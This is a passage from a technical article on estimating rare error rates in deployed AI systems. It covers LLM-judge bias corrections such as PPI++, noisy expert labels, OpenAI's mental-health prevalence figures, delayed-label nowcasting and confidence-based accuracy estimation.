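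A deployed system's error rate also depends on which prompts people send. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses this for benchmark tasks by learning which inputs tend to cause failures, sampling more of them, and reweighting the results. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate at error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. Direct sampling would need about 100 million cases to match that precision at an error rate of 0.01%.

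In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) broke a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Four successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 give excessively long answers. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and different distributions gave substantially different results, so they say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

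Still lower probabilities are hard to estimate even in small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs causing the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while a method based on the models' internal activations tended to overestimate. The rule of three doesn't apply to a zero from such a search, because the search was not a series of random checks.

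The other approach is to extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. They transform each p to −log(−log p) and take the ten highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, these values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst query in the larger set would be to produce the behaviour.

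When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but much too coarse for an error rate. The forecasts use ten data points and assume that the line through them stays straight beyond them. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while large chatbots answer billions of queries a day. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. But people trying to misuse a model adapt their queries to it, so the most dangerous queries in deployment may be unlike any in the test set.

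## How can an automatic judge stretch a small number of human labels?

Random audits are expensive because an expert has to read every sampled conversation. An automatic judge costs cents rather than dollars, so it can label all the traffic, but its raw count is wrong. If 2% of the assistant's conversations are bad, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.7% of all conversations, and only 27% of its flags are right. Labelling more conversations wouldn't help, because the sampling error of the 6.7% is already below 0.03 percentage points, while its bias is 4.7 points.

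The operator can instead use a random sample of expert labels to correct the judge. The choice of correction matters a lot when errors are rare. In the running example, the best method makes an estimate from 1,000 expert labels about as precise as one from 1,300 labels without the judge, while two well-known alternatives are less precise than using the expert labels alone.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

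Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Let θ be the true error rate and p the share of conversations that the judge flags. The flags consist of the errors it catches and the good conversations it flags by mistake:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

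For the assistant, this is 0.017/0.85, or 2%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad conversations equally often. (Randomised response, a survey method that deliberately adds noise to sensitive answers, uses the same algebra.)

The formula requires the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and when errors are rare, a small mistake about specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the true specificity is 95% but the operator uses 94%, the estimate falls from 2% to 0.8%. Using 96% raises it to 3.1%, and using 93% makes it negative. By comparison, using a sensitivity of 80% instead of the true 90% only raises the estimate to 2.3%. Because there are 49 good conversations for every bad one, a small mistake about specificity shifts the estimate about 49 times as far as an equal mistake about sensitivity.

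The operator has to estimate the specificity from labels. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 980 good ones, enough to estimate the specificity to within about 1.4 points either way. The resulting estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 0.82 points, nearly twice the 0.44 points from counting errors in the same sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure the judge and does not use the number of errors the experts found.

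### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The operator takes the judge's flag rate over all the traffic and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the random sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all conversations + mean of (human label − judge label) in the sample

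Suppose the experts find errors in 23 of 1,000 sampled conversations, and the judge flags 75 of the 1,000, including 20 of those 23. The judge's rate in the sample is 7.5% − 2.3% = 5.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 6.7% gives an estimated error rate of 1.5%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. The judge's average bias in a random sample matches, on average, its bias in the full traffic, so adding the correction cancels the bias and leaves the error rate human labelers would find. The operator doesn't need to know which conversations the judge gets wrong, or whether it is stricter with long answers than short ones.

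Survey statisticians have used this estimator for decades when they have a rough prediction for every member of a population but an accurate measurement for only a sample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the formula to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* also says that its estimate of a mean is the survey difference estimator. The newer work has mainly extended the idea to other statistics and to predictions from black-box models.

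An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. With 1,000 labels and a very large pool of judged conversations, the variance of the PPI estimate is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference divided by 1,000. That difference is non-zero whenever the judge is wrong, which is in 5.1% of conversations (4.9% false alarms and 0.2% missed errors). Its variance is 0.051 − 0.047² ≈ 0.049, so the standard error is √(0.049/1,000), or 0.70 percentage points.

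The human labels alone have a variance of only 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.020, so plain PPI makes the estimate worse here. A judge that never flagged anything would harm the estimate less, because it would be wrong in only 2% of conversations. As a rough rule, plain PPI helps only if the judge's mistakes are rarer than the errors it is meant to detect.

### Giving the judge less weight

PPI++ fixes this by adding a weight, λ:

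estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the invented sample, the judge flags 7.5% of conversations, compared with 6.7% of all traffic. The sample therefore contains too many flagged conversations, and probably slightly too many errors. Plain PPI subtracts the whole 0.8 points, as if every extra flag were an error, although only about 27% of flags are.

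When both labels are yes or no and the judged pool is very large, the best λ is the error rate among flagged conversations minus the error rate among unflagged ones. Here λ is 26.9% − 0.2%, or about 0.27, so the estimate becomes 2.3% − 0.27 × 0.8% = 2.1%. This is the same as estimating the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged conversations and weighting each rate by that group's share of the traffic.

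The variance is now θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts' labels. For this judge ρ² is 0.23, which gives a standard error of 0.39 points.

| Method | Estimate from the invented sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.7% | 0.03, plus a bias of 4.7 |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 2.3% | 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.3% | 0.82 |
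| PPI | 1.5% | 0.70 |
| PPI++ | 2.1% | 0.39 |

This ranking of the three corrections holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also proved that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions. Fitting the error rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood is equally precise because it also uses the number of errors the experts found.

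### How good the judge has to be

A convenient way to express the gain is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of conversations. In the running example this is about 1,290, so the judge saves the operator roughly 290 expert reviews. At the $29.50 per case assumed earlier, those reviews would cost about $8,600. Judging all million conversations to save that money would only make sense if each verdict cost less than a cent, though the operator could get most of the gain by judging a much smaller random sample.

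Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where the gain is roughly 1.5 times, but not when it is below 0.2. The assistant's judge is barely above 0.2 because of its false alarms, even though its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sound respectable. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would make 1,000 labels as informative as 1,380, while raising its specificity to 98% would make them as informative as 1,720.

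The gain also depends on the error rate. The same judge would make 1,000 labels worth about 3,600 if half the assistant's conversations contained errors, but only about 1,015 if one in 1,000 did. Operators most need extra labels for rare harms, where the gain is smallest. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions using retrieved documents, found a similar limit when it added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled cases. The judge often accepted failures as successes, and large volumes of its labels could not replace even modest amounts of human labelling.

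Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with humans and then analyse its raw scores. Arawjo tested this practice by simulating comparisons between equally good systems, where any significant difference was a false alarm. For yes-or-no labels, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced a false alarm about 37% of the time in one setting, instead of the intended 5%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and many researchers would call 0.81 "almost perfect". On rating scales, the risk of a false alarm was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge can agree with humans on most cases and still score one system slightly too high, for example because its answers are longer, and a large sample makes that small error statistically significant.

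Correction fixed this in the simulations as long as the human-labelled cases were a random sample. Arawjo also warns against tuning the judge's prompt on the same labels that will later be used to correct it. The judge then fits those cases unusually well, so the correction understates the judge's bias on the rest. Arawjo advises using separate cases for tuning and at least 30 human labels for each system in the comparison.

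### Tests on real labels

Researchers usually test these methods on datasets that humans have fully labelled. They hide most of the labels, estimate the overall rate from the rest, and compare the estimate with the true rate.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested PPI++, which combines human labels with a judge's, on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as containing a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, marked 65.5%, which overestimated the rate by about 13 points. Each of 1,000 trials kept only 100 expert labels. The 90% intervals from those labels alone were 16.4 points wide on average. PPI++ narrowed them by 16%, to 13.7 points, about the width that 143 expert labels would give without the judge.

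Two refinements narrowed the interval slightly more. Giving more labels to cases where the judge reported low confidence cut the width by 18%. Dividing the cases by application, such as finance or programming, and correcting the judge separately in each group cut it by 20%. All these intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judge's own interval was only 6.6 points wide and almost always missed the true rate.

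These results are encouraging, but half of the R-Judge cases were unsafe. An operator whose assistant fails 2% of the time should expect a smaller gain from a judge of similar quality. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels in each group but spread only 100 labels over five groups in their own test. The intervals were still reliable, but groups with only one or two errors would be a harder test.

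Chen and colleagues compared the corrections in simulations with 2,000 cases. Error rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges' sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. With the worst judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

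They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three rivals. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and they kept a tenth of them. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The usual formula gives narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points wide, from the human votes alone. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J between 0.14 and 0.46 on these comparisons, so they were probably too weak to help much. PPI++ avoided the large errors of the raw judge scores, which for some pairs gave intervals that never contained the true win rate.

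Another approach is to limit how bad the judge is assumed to be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate. It then finds the error rate that best fits all the data while keeping both figures within their ranges. This stops a few odd labels from producing an implausible estimate of either figure, but it introduces some bias because the true figures may lie outside the ranges.

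Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small language model. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, an improvement similar to adding roughly 10% more labels. A version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. Their theory covers only a simpler case, in which the operator sets the sensitivity and the false alarm rate to single fixed values. If those values are wrong, they cause a bias that more data cannot remove. The theory doesn't fully cover the ranges used in practice, which were estimated from the same labels as the error rate.

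### Using the judge to choose what experts read

The operator would get a more precise estimate by running the judge first and using its flags to stratify the sample, instead of having the experts label a simple random sample. With 1,000 labels, Neyman allocation would assign about 410 to flagged conversations and 590 to unflagged ones. The standard error would be 0.23 points, compared with 0.39 for PPI++ on a simple random sample. Stratifying would match the precision of about 3,700 simple random labels used without the judge, whereas PPI++ would match 1,290. As in the earlier stratified audit, a symmetric interval would be misleading, because the 590 unflagged conversations would contain only one or two errors on average.

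*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines adaptive selection with intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. In one test, three inexpensive judges labelled news headlines, 55% of which human annotators had marked as misinformation. The method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the best competing method. For an interval 14 points wide, the saving was only 9%.

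### Moving a judge to another system

An operator who has measured a judge's accuracy once would like to reuse the figures next month or for the next model. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

Suppose the assistant improves and only 1% of its conversations are now bad, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then flags 5.85% of conversations, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly returns 1%. Reusing the old error rates among flagged and unflagged conversations would give 1.8%, because the judge's precision has fallen along with the error rate. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it can use labels from another period or system, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

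That condition can easily fail. Suppose the new model writes longer answers and the judge wrongly flags slightly more of them, lowering its specificity from 95% to 94%. If the true error rate is still 2%, the operator's old figures give an estimate of 3.2%. If the true rate has halved to 1%, they give 2.2%, and the operator would conclude that the update had not reduced the error rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from such a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J. With labels from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only if its weight λ equals 1/J, and at that value it is the same as Rogan–Gladen. For the assistant's judge, λ would have to rise from 0.27 to 1.18, and the operator would lose the precision that made PPI++ attractive.

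In one of Fiedler's experiments, the judge graded one model so much worse than another that their ranking was reversed. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Its raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A second judge also gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence.

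PPI++ with separate human labels for each model identified the right winner but overestimated its lead at 14 or 15 points. On maths questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the judges' accuracy did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing a correction is safe.

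Similar problems can arise within a single dataset. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), language models labeled online conversations, and their labels created patterns of their own, such as an apparent escalation after comments that address someone as "you". This happened even though the models agreed well with humans overall, and correcting for their measured error rates did not fix it. An operator comparing error rates between languages or kinds of user should therefore obtain some human labels in each group, even if it has a good correction for the overall rate.

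### When the experts are wrong too

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations are bad, but experts miss 10% of the bad ones and wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as bad. They would label 1.8% + 0.98% ≈ 2.8% of conversations as bad. PPI and PPI++ would also converge to 2.8%, and more labels would only narrow the interval around it.

The same mistakes would distort the measurement of the judge. Measured against these experts' labels, a perfect judge would appear to have a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of only 65%, because more than a third of the conversations the experts mark as bad are fine. But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the experts, for instance by accepting the same plausible but outdated medical advice, it looks better than it is.

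The operator can improve the estimate by getting second opinions on only some cases. Out of 1,000 conversations, these experts would mark about 28 as bad. Sending those 28 to two more experts and taking the majority verdict would lower the estimate to 1.8%, with 56 extra reviews. This is still below the true rate because the first expert missed some bad conversations. Having three experts read all 1,000 would give 1.97%, but would take 2,000 extra reviews. Both figures assume that experts make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because hard cases tend to mislead everyone.

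Sometimes there is no agreed correct label. Martinon and colleagues list disagreement among annotators as an unsolved problem for their methods, because it makes the quantity they are estimating uncertain. One practical option is to define an error as anything that most members of a specified panel would call an error. The error rate is then well defined, though it may change if the panel changes.

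### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

Imperfect labels matter most for very rare conditions, such as those OpenAI reported on in October 2025. It estimated rates among weekly users of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% for psychosis or mania, and 0.15% for potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

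OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures could change materially as its definitions and methods improved. Its announcement gives no confidence intervals, sensitivity or specificity for the labelling process. To see how much sensitivity and specificity could matter, suppose the published shares are uncorrected and the whole process, including any human review, identifies 80% of the users it is meant to find. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives the following true shares.

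| Specificity for users | Suicidal planning or intent (reported 0.15%) | Psychosis or mania (reported 0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 0.09% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 99.93% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | Not possible |

If the specificity is 99.9% rather than 100%, the suicide estimate falls from about 1.5 million people to 500,000. To distinguish between these two specificities, OpenAI would need reference labels that wrongly flag far fewer than one user in 1,000. That standard is hard to meet when experts are judging a stranger's state of mind from text.

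Counting users makes it harder still, because each user sends many messages. At an average of 22 messages a week, a process that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would flag about 0.22% of unaffected users every week if the mistakes were independent. That is more than the reported share for suicide. OpenAI's process must make fewer such mistakes, or the published figure would be higher, but even a very low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the figure. Missed cases have the opposite effect, so the true numbers could also be higher than those reported.

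OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. That rate doesn't show how often they would agree on whether a user showed signs of suicidal intent, and it is more relevant to OpenAI's claims about the quality of ChatGPT's responses. If two clinicians each judge good and bad responses correctly with the same probability a, and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each is right 82% to 87% of the time.

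A clinician who was right 85% of the time would be far too inaccurate for measuring a rare failure. If 2% of responses were undesirable, that clinician would mark about 16% of all responses as undesirable. But OpenAI's clinicians were reviewing responses in serious mental-health situations, and they would presumably make fewer mistakes about responses in ordinary situations. Some of their disagreements may also reflect differences of professional opinion.

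OpenAI also estimated that its update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65% for both mental-health emergencies and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Labelling mistakes can distort a comparison over time, though less than they distort an estimate of the rate at a single time. Suppose the true rate of bad responses fell by 80%, from 10% to 2%. The rate measured by the assistant's judge would fall by only about 50%, from 13.5% to 6.7%, because the judge's false alarms would hardly change. If the new model's style also changed how often the judge raised false alarms, the measured reduction could be too large or too small.

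The clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. This improvement is smaller than the other figures but doesn't contradict them, because the clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor and used deliberately difficult conversations.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated its prevalence estimates since. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. It also reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, gives figures for time spent. For example, under 2% of teenagers use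 the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. Compliance rates in simulations and session lengths don't measure how many users are in distress.

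## What can be said about the error rate before the labels arrive?

A random audit works when an expert can judge a case immediately, but a loan default or card fraud may not show up for months. In the meantime, the operator can count the errors found so far and correct for those still to come, or estimate the error rate from the model's confidence scores, without any labels.

### Correcting for delay

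Suppose a payments company's model approves 10,000 payments on one day, and 200 of them (2%) are fraudulent. The company learns of each fraud when the customer disputes the payment. The delay before a dispute is exponential with a median of 30 days, so half of the disputes arrive within 30 days, half of the rest within the next 30, and so on. Assume for now that customers eventually dispute every fraudulent payment and never dispute a genuine one.

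The delay distribution gives the probability F(t) that a label arrives within t days. For cases of the same age, F(t) is also the expected completeness, meaning the share of the labels that will eventually arrive that has arrived so far. Here

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

After 10 days, completeness is 0.206, and the company has heard of about 41 frauds. The naive error rate is 0.4%. Dividing 41 by 0.206 gives 199 frauds, or an error rate of 2.0%.

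The corrected figure is noisy because the division multiplies chance variation in the early count by almost five. A 95% interval that treats the count as a Poisson variable runs from 1.4% to 2.7%. After 90 days, completeness is 88%, the count is about 175, and the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Both intervals assume the company knows the delay distribution exactly.

Without the correction, a steady error rate looks like an improving one. If the company approves the same number of payments every day and 2% of each day's payments are fraudulent, a chart drawn today will show 1.6% for payments made 60 to 90 days ago, 1.3% for those made 30 to 60 days ago, and 0.6% for the last 30 days. The company could wait until each month's labels are nearly complete, but its estimate would then be half a year out of date.

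### Why recent delays look too short

The company has to estimate the delay distribution from past disputes, but the recorded delays are too short on average to use without correction. A payment made 10 days ago can appear among the disputes only if the customer disputed it within 10 days. Slower disputes about that day's payments are still missing. Statisticians call this right truncation.

If the company has been running for 60 days at a steady volume, the disputes it has recorded have a median delay of about 13 days, although the true median is 30. If the company used 13 days as the median, it would calculate that 41% of disputes arrive within 10 days and estimate an error rate of 1.0%, half the true rate.

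The remedy is to compare each delay only with the delays the company could have seen by now. Let g(d) be the probability density of a delay of d days, and G(d) the probability of a delay of at most d days. If a payment made 10 days ago was disputed after 5 days, that delay contributes g(5)/G(10) to the likelihood instead of g(5). The company then chooses the delay distribution that makes all its recorded delays most probable. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) used this correction to estimate how long cases took to reach the health authorities.

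Survival models describe the delay through its hazard, which is the probability that a label arrives on day d if it hasn't arrived earlier. The probability of a delay of exactly d days is the hazard on day d multiplied by the probability that no label arrived on any earlier day. The hazard is convenient because it can vary with the calendar. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) models it with a logistic regression, which can account for slower reporting at weekends or when health offices are overloaded.

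The analyst must also choose a maximum delay. Lison and colleagues advise choosing one long enough to cover nearly all cases and dropping any that took longer. Recording those cases as having the maximum delay instead would bring back some of the truncation bias.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists use the term nowcasting for estimating how many people fell ill in recent days, before many of the reports have arrived. They start from a reporting triangle, a table whose newest rows are the least complete. The payments company could draw one up on 1 April, covering three days with 10,000 approved payments each.

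| Approved on | Disputes within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 98 | 147 | 172 |
| 31 January | 106 | 155 | ? |
| 2 March | 97 | ? | ? |

In the first two rows, the number of disputes grew by a factor of (147 + 155)/(98 + 106) = 1.48 between day 30 and day 60. In the first row, it grew by another factor of 172/147 = 1.17 by day 90. Multiplying the 97 disputes from 2 March by both factors gives about 168 within 90 days. Insurers have long used this method, the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed. It needs no formula for the delay distribution, but it leaves out disputes that arrive after day 90, which are an eighth of the total in this example.

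Overton and colleagues extended the chain ladder for the 2022 mpox outbreak. Their model multiplies a smooth curve for the number of cases each day by the probability of each reporting delay, and adjusts for the day of the week. Lison and colleagues' nowcast keeps the cases already reported and simulates only the missing ones, so its uncertainty shrinks as reports come in.

The mpox nowcasts worked well once the reporting system had stabilized. The best version's 95% prediction intervals contained the eventual count 94% of the time, whether cases were counted by the date of the specimen or the date symptoms began. For symptom dates, Overton and colleagues scored only July and August, leaving out June because the reporting of those dates was collapsing.

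### When the delay changes

Suppose the payments company adds a dispute button to its app, and the median delay falls from 30 days to 20. After 10 days, the company has now heard of 59 of the 200 frauds. If it still divides by the old completeness of 0.206, it gets an error rate of 2.8% and wrongly concludes that the rate has risen by about 40%.

The early count can't show which explanation is right, because a real rise to 2.8% with the old delay would also produce 59 disputes in 10 days. After 30 days the two explanations predict 142 and 129 disputes, which are still too close to tell apart reliably. The company can't distinguish between the explanations with much confidence until about 60 days, when they predict 213 and 175.

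The English mpox data changed in this way several times. On 30 June 2022 the laboratories added a day of processing, and in early July they stopped processing tests on Sundays. Overton and colleagues learned this from the people who managed the data and added the extra day to the older records so that past delays matched current practice. With that adjustment, the 95% intervals for specimen dates covered the eventual count 94% of the time, up from 91%. An AI operator could do the same if it kept a log of changes to its complaint form, support hours and review team.

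A fall in the number of people who report at all is harder to handle, because a delay distribution describes only the labels that will eventually arrive and can't show that there will be fewer of them. Local health teams had collected symptom dates through questionnaires, which became optional as the outbreak grew. The share of cases with a recorded symptom date fell from over 90% before June to around 50% from mid-July. Between mid-June and mid-July the nowcasts were first too high, because the model allowed for dates that never arrived, and then too low, because it projected the decline forward after the share had stabilised.

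### Not yet or never

Ten days after the approvals, 9,959 payments have no dispute. Nearly all of them are genuine, but about 159 are frauds that the customers haven't disputed yet. Online advertisers have the same problem when a click hasn't led to a purchase, since the customer may still buy later. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 finding that more than half of purchases come over 24 hours after the click. Treating every click without a purchase so far as a failure therefore underestimates the purchase rate.

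Delayed-feedback models estimate how likely each silent case is to be a late one. Let q be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and S(t) = 1 − F(t) the probability that a dispute takes longer than t days. A payment can be silent after t days because it is genuine, with probability 1 − q, or because it is fraudulent and the dispute is late, with probability q × S(t). The probability that a silent payment is fraudulent is therefore

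w = q × S(t) / (1 − q + q × S(t))

With q at 2% and S(10) at 0.794, w is 1.6%, and 1.6% of 9,959 is 159. The company doesn't know q, but it can start from the naive 0.41%, calculate w, add the expected late frauds to the 41 known ones, and recalculate q. Repeating these steps moves the estimate from 0.41% to 0.73%, then 0.99%, and eventually it settles at 2.0%. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

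With a single q and a single delay distribution, the model gives the same estimate as dividing by completeness. It becomes more useful when q and the delay both depend on the case, for instance because customers notice large frauds sooner than small ones. The 2014 model assumed an exponential delay. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that assigns a probability to each day after the click up to a cutoff, and a single probability to all later days.

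Estimating q and the delay together from recent data alone is much harder. An error rate of 2% with a median delay of 30 days would produce about 41 disputes in the first 10 days, 22 of them in the first five. An error rate of 1% with a median delay of 13 days would also produce about 41, with 23 in the first five. No statistical method can reliably tell these two cases apart from 10 days of data.

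Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, study this problem for cases such as a disease whose onset date becomes known only later. They point out that a short observation window may not contain enough information to identify the model. They therefore estimate the whole model on an older group with a long follow-up, carry some of the estimates over to the new group, and fit only the rest. The company could borrow the delay distribution in this way, but the estimate would then depend on the delay staying the same.

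None of these methods recovers errors that nobody ever reports. If customers dispute only half of the fraudulent payments, all the estimates above converge on 1%. Waiting also doesn't help with payments the model blocked, because nobody finds out whether those were genuine.

### Estimating errors from a model's confidence

The day after the approvals, completeness is about 2%, and the company has heard of perhaps five frauds. But it already has the model's estimate of the probability that each payment is genuine. One minus this probability is in effect the model's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong about that payment.

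Suppose the model gave 8,000 of the approved payments a 99.5% chance of being genuine, 1,500 a 95% chance and 500 an 83% chance. If those probabilities are calibrated, the company should expect 40 + 75 + 85 = 200 frauds, or 2%. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the model is perfectly calibrated. It also derives an interval for this estimate by treating each case as a coin toss with its own probability. Here the 95% interval runs from about 174 to 226 frauds, or 1.7% to 2.3%.

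The interval accounts only for random variation in the outcomes. If fraud were one percentage point more common in every group than the model's figures imply, the true rate would be 3%, but the company would still calculate an interval from 1.7% to 2.3%.

Raw confidence scores are rarely calibrated, so the operator has to adjust them using older, labelled cases. The simplest way is to take the past payments with scores near 95%, find the share that turned out to be genuine, and use that share in place of the score. Analysts usually measure the remaining miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bins by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

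*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the estimated accuracy can't be off by more than the calibration error. It may be off by less, because overconfidence in some bins partly cancels underconfidence in others. But if the model is overconfident in every bin, the estimated error rate is too low by the full calibration error. A calibration error of one percentage point hardly matters for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but it is half the error rate of a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

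Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with seven kinds of classifier. They calibrated each one on 25,000 labelled cases, then made difficult cases more common and estimated accuracy in batches of 500. In the harder of two tasks, the accuracy of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 92% to 87%. The estimates were off by one point on average, roughly what chance would produce in batches that small. Logistic regression, a simpler method that couldn't represent the pattern in the data, had a calibration error of only 0.1% before the change. Afterwards its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and the estimates were off by 27 points.

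### When the inputs change

A model that was well calibrated on old cases can be badly calibrated on new ones, because a single score can cover different kinds of case. Suppose a model gives some payments a 95% chance of being genuine. Three-quarters of them are domestic, of which 98% are genuine, and the rest are foreign, of which 86% are genuine. Overall, 95% are genuine, so the score is calibrated. In the holiday season the foreign share rises to half, and only 92% of the payments with that score are genuine. This is a covariate shift, since domestic and foreign payments are each as likely to be genuine as they were before.

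Białek and colleagues' method, called PAPE, recalibrates the scores for the new mix without any new labels. It has four steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and use it to weight each old case by how much more common such cases have become. With n_old old cases and n_new new ones, the weight is (n_old/n_new) × p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the case is new. Here foreign payments get a weight of 2, and domestic payments, whose share has fallen from 75% to 50%, get a weight of 2/3.
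2. Recalibrate the scores on the old, labelled cases, using these weights. For payments that scored 95%, the weighted share of genuine ones is 0.75 × 2/3 × 98% + 0.25 × 2 × 86% = 92%.
3. Apply the new calibration to the scores of the new cases.
4. Average the resulting probabilities of error. For measures such as precision, estimate the expected numbers of correct and incorrect flags first.

The company doesn't have to know that foreign payments are the problem, because the classifier in the first step can pick up any difference that its inputs reveal.

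Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a job, using US census data from all 50 states. They trained models on 2015 data, used labelled 2016 data as the old cases, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. Removing small datasets and useless models left 959 combinations of model and dataset, with 36,675 batches of 2,000 people. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in standard errors, for accuracy and for F1, which combines precision and recall.

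| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
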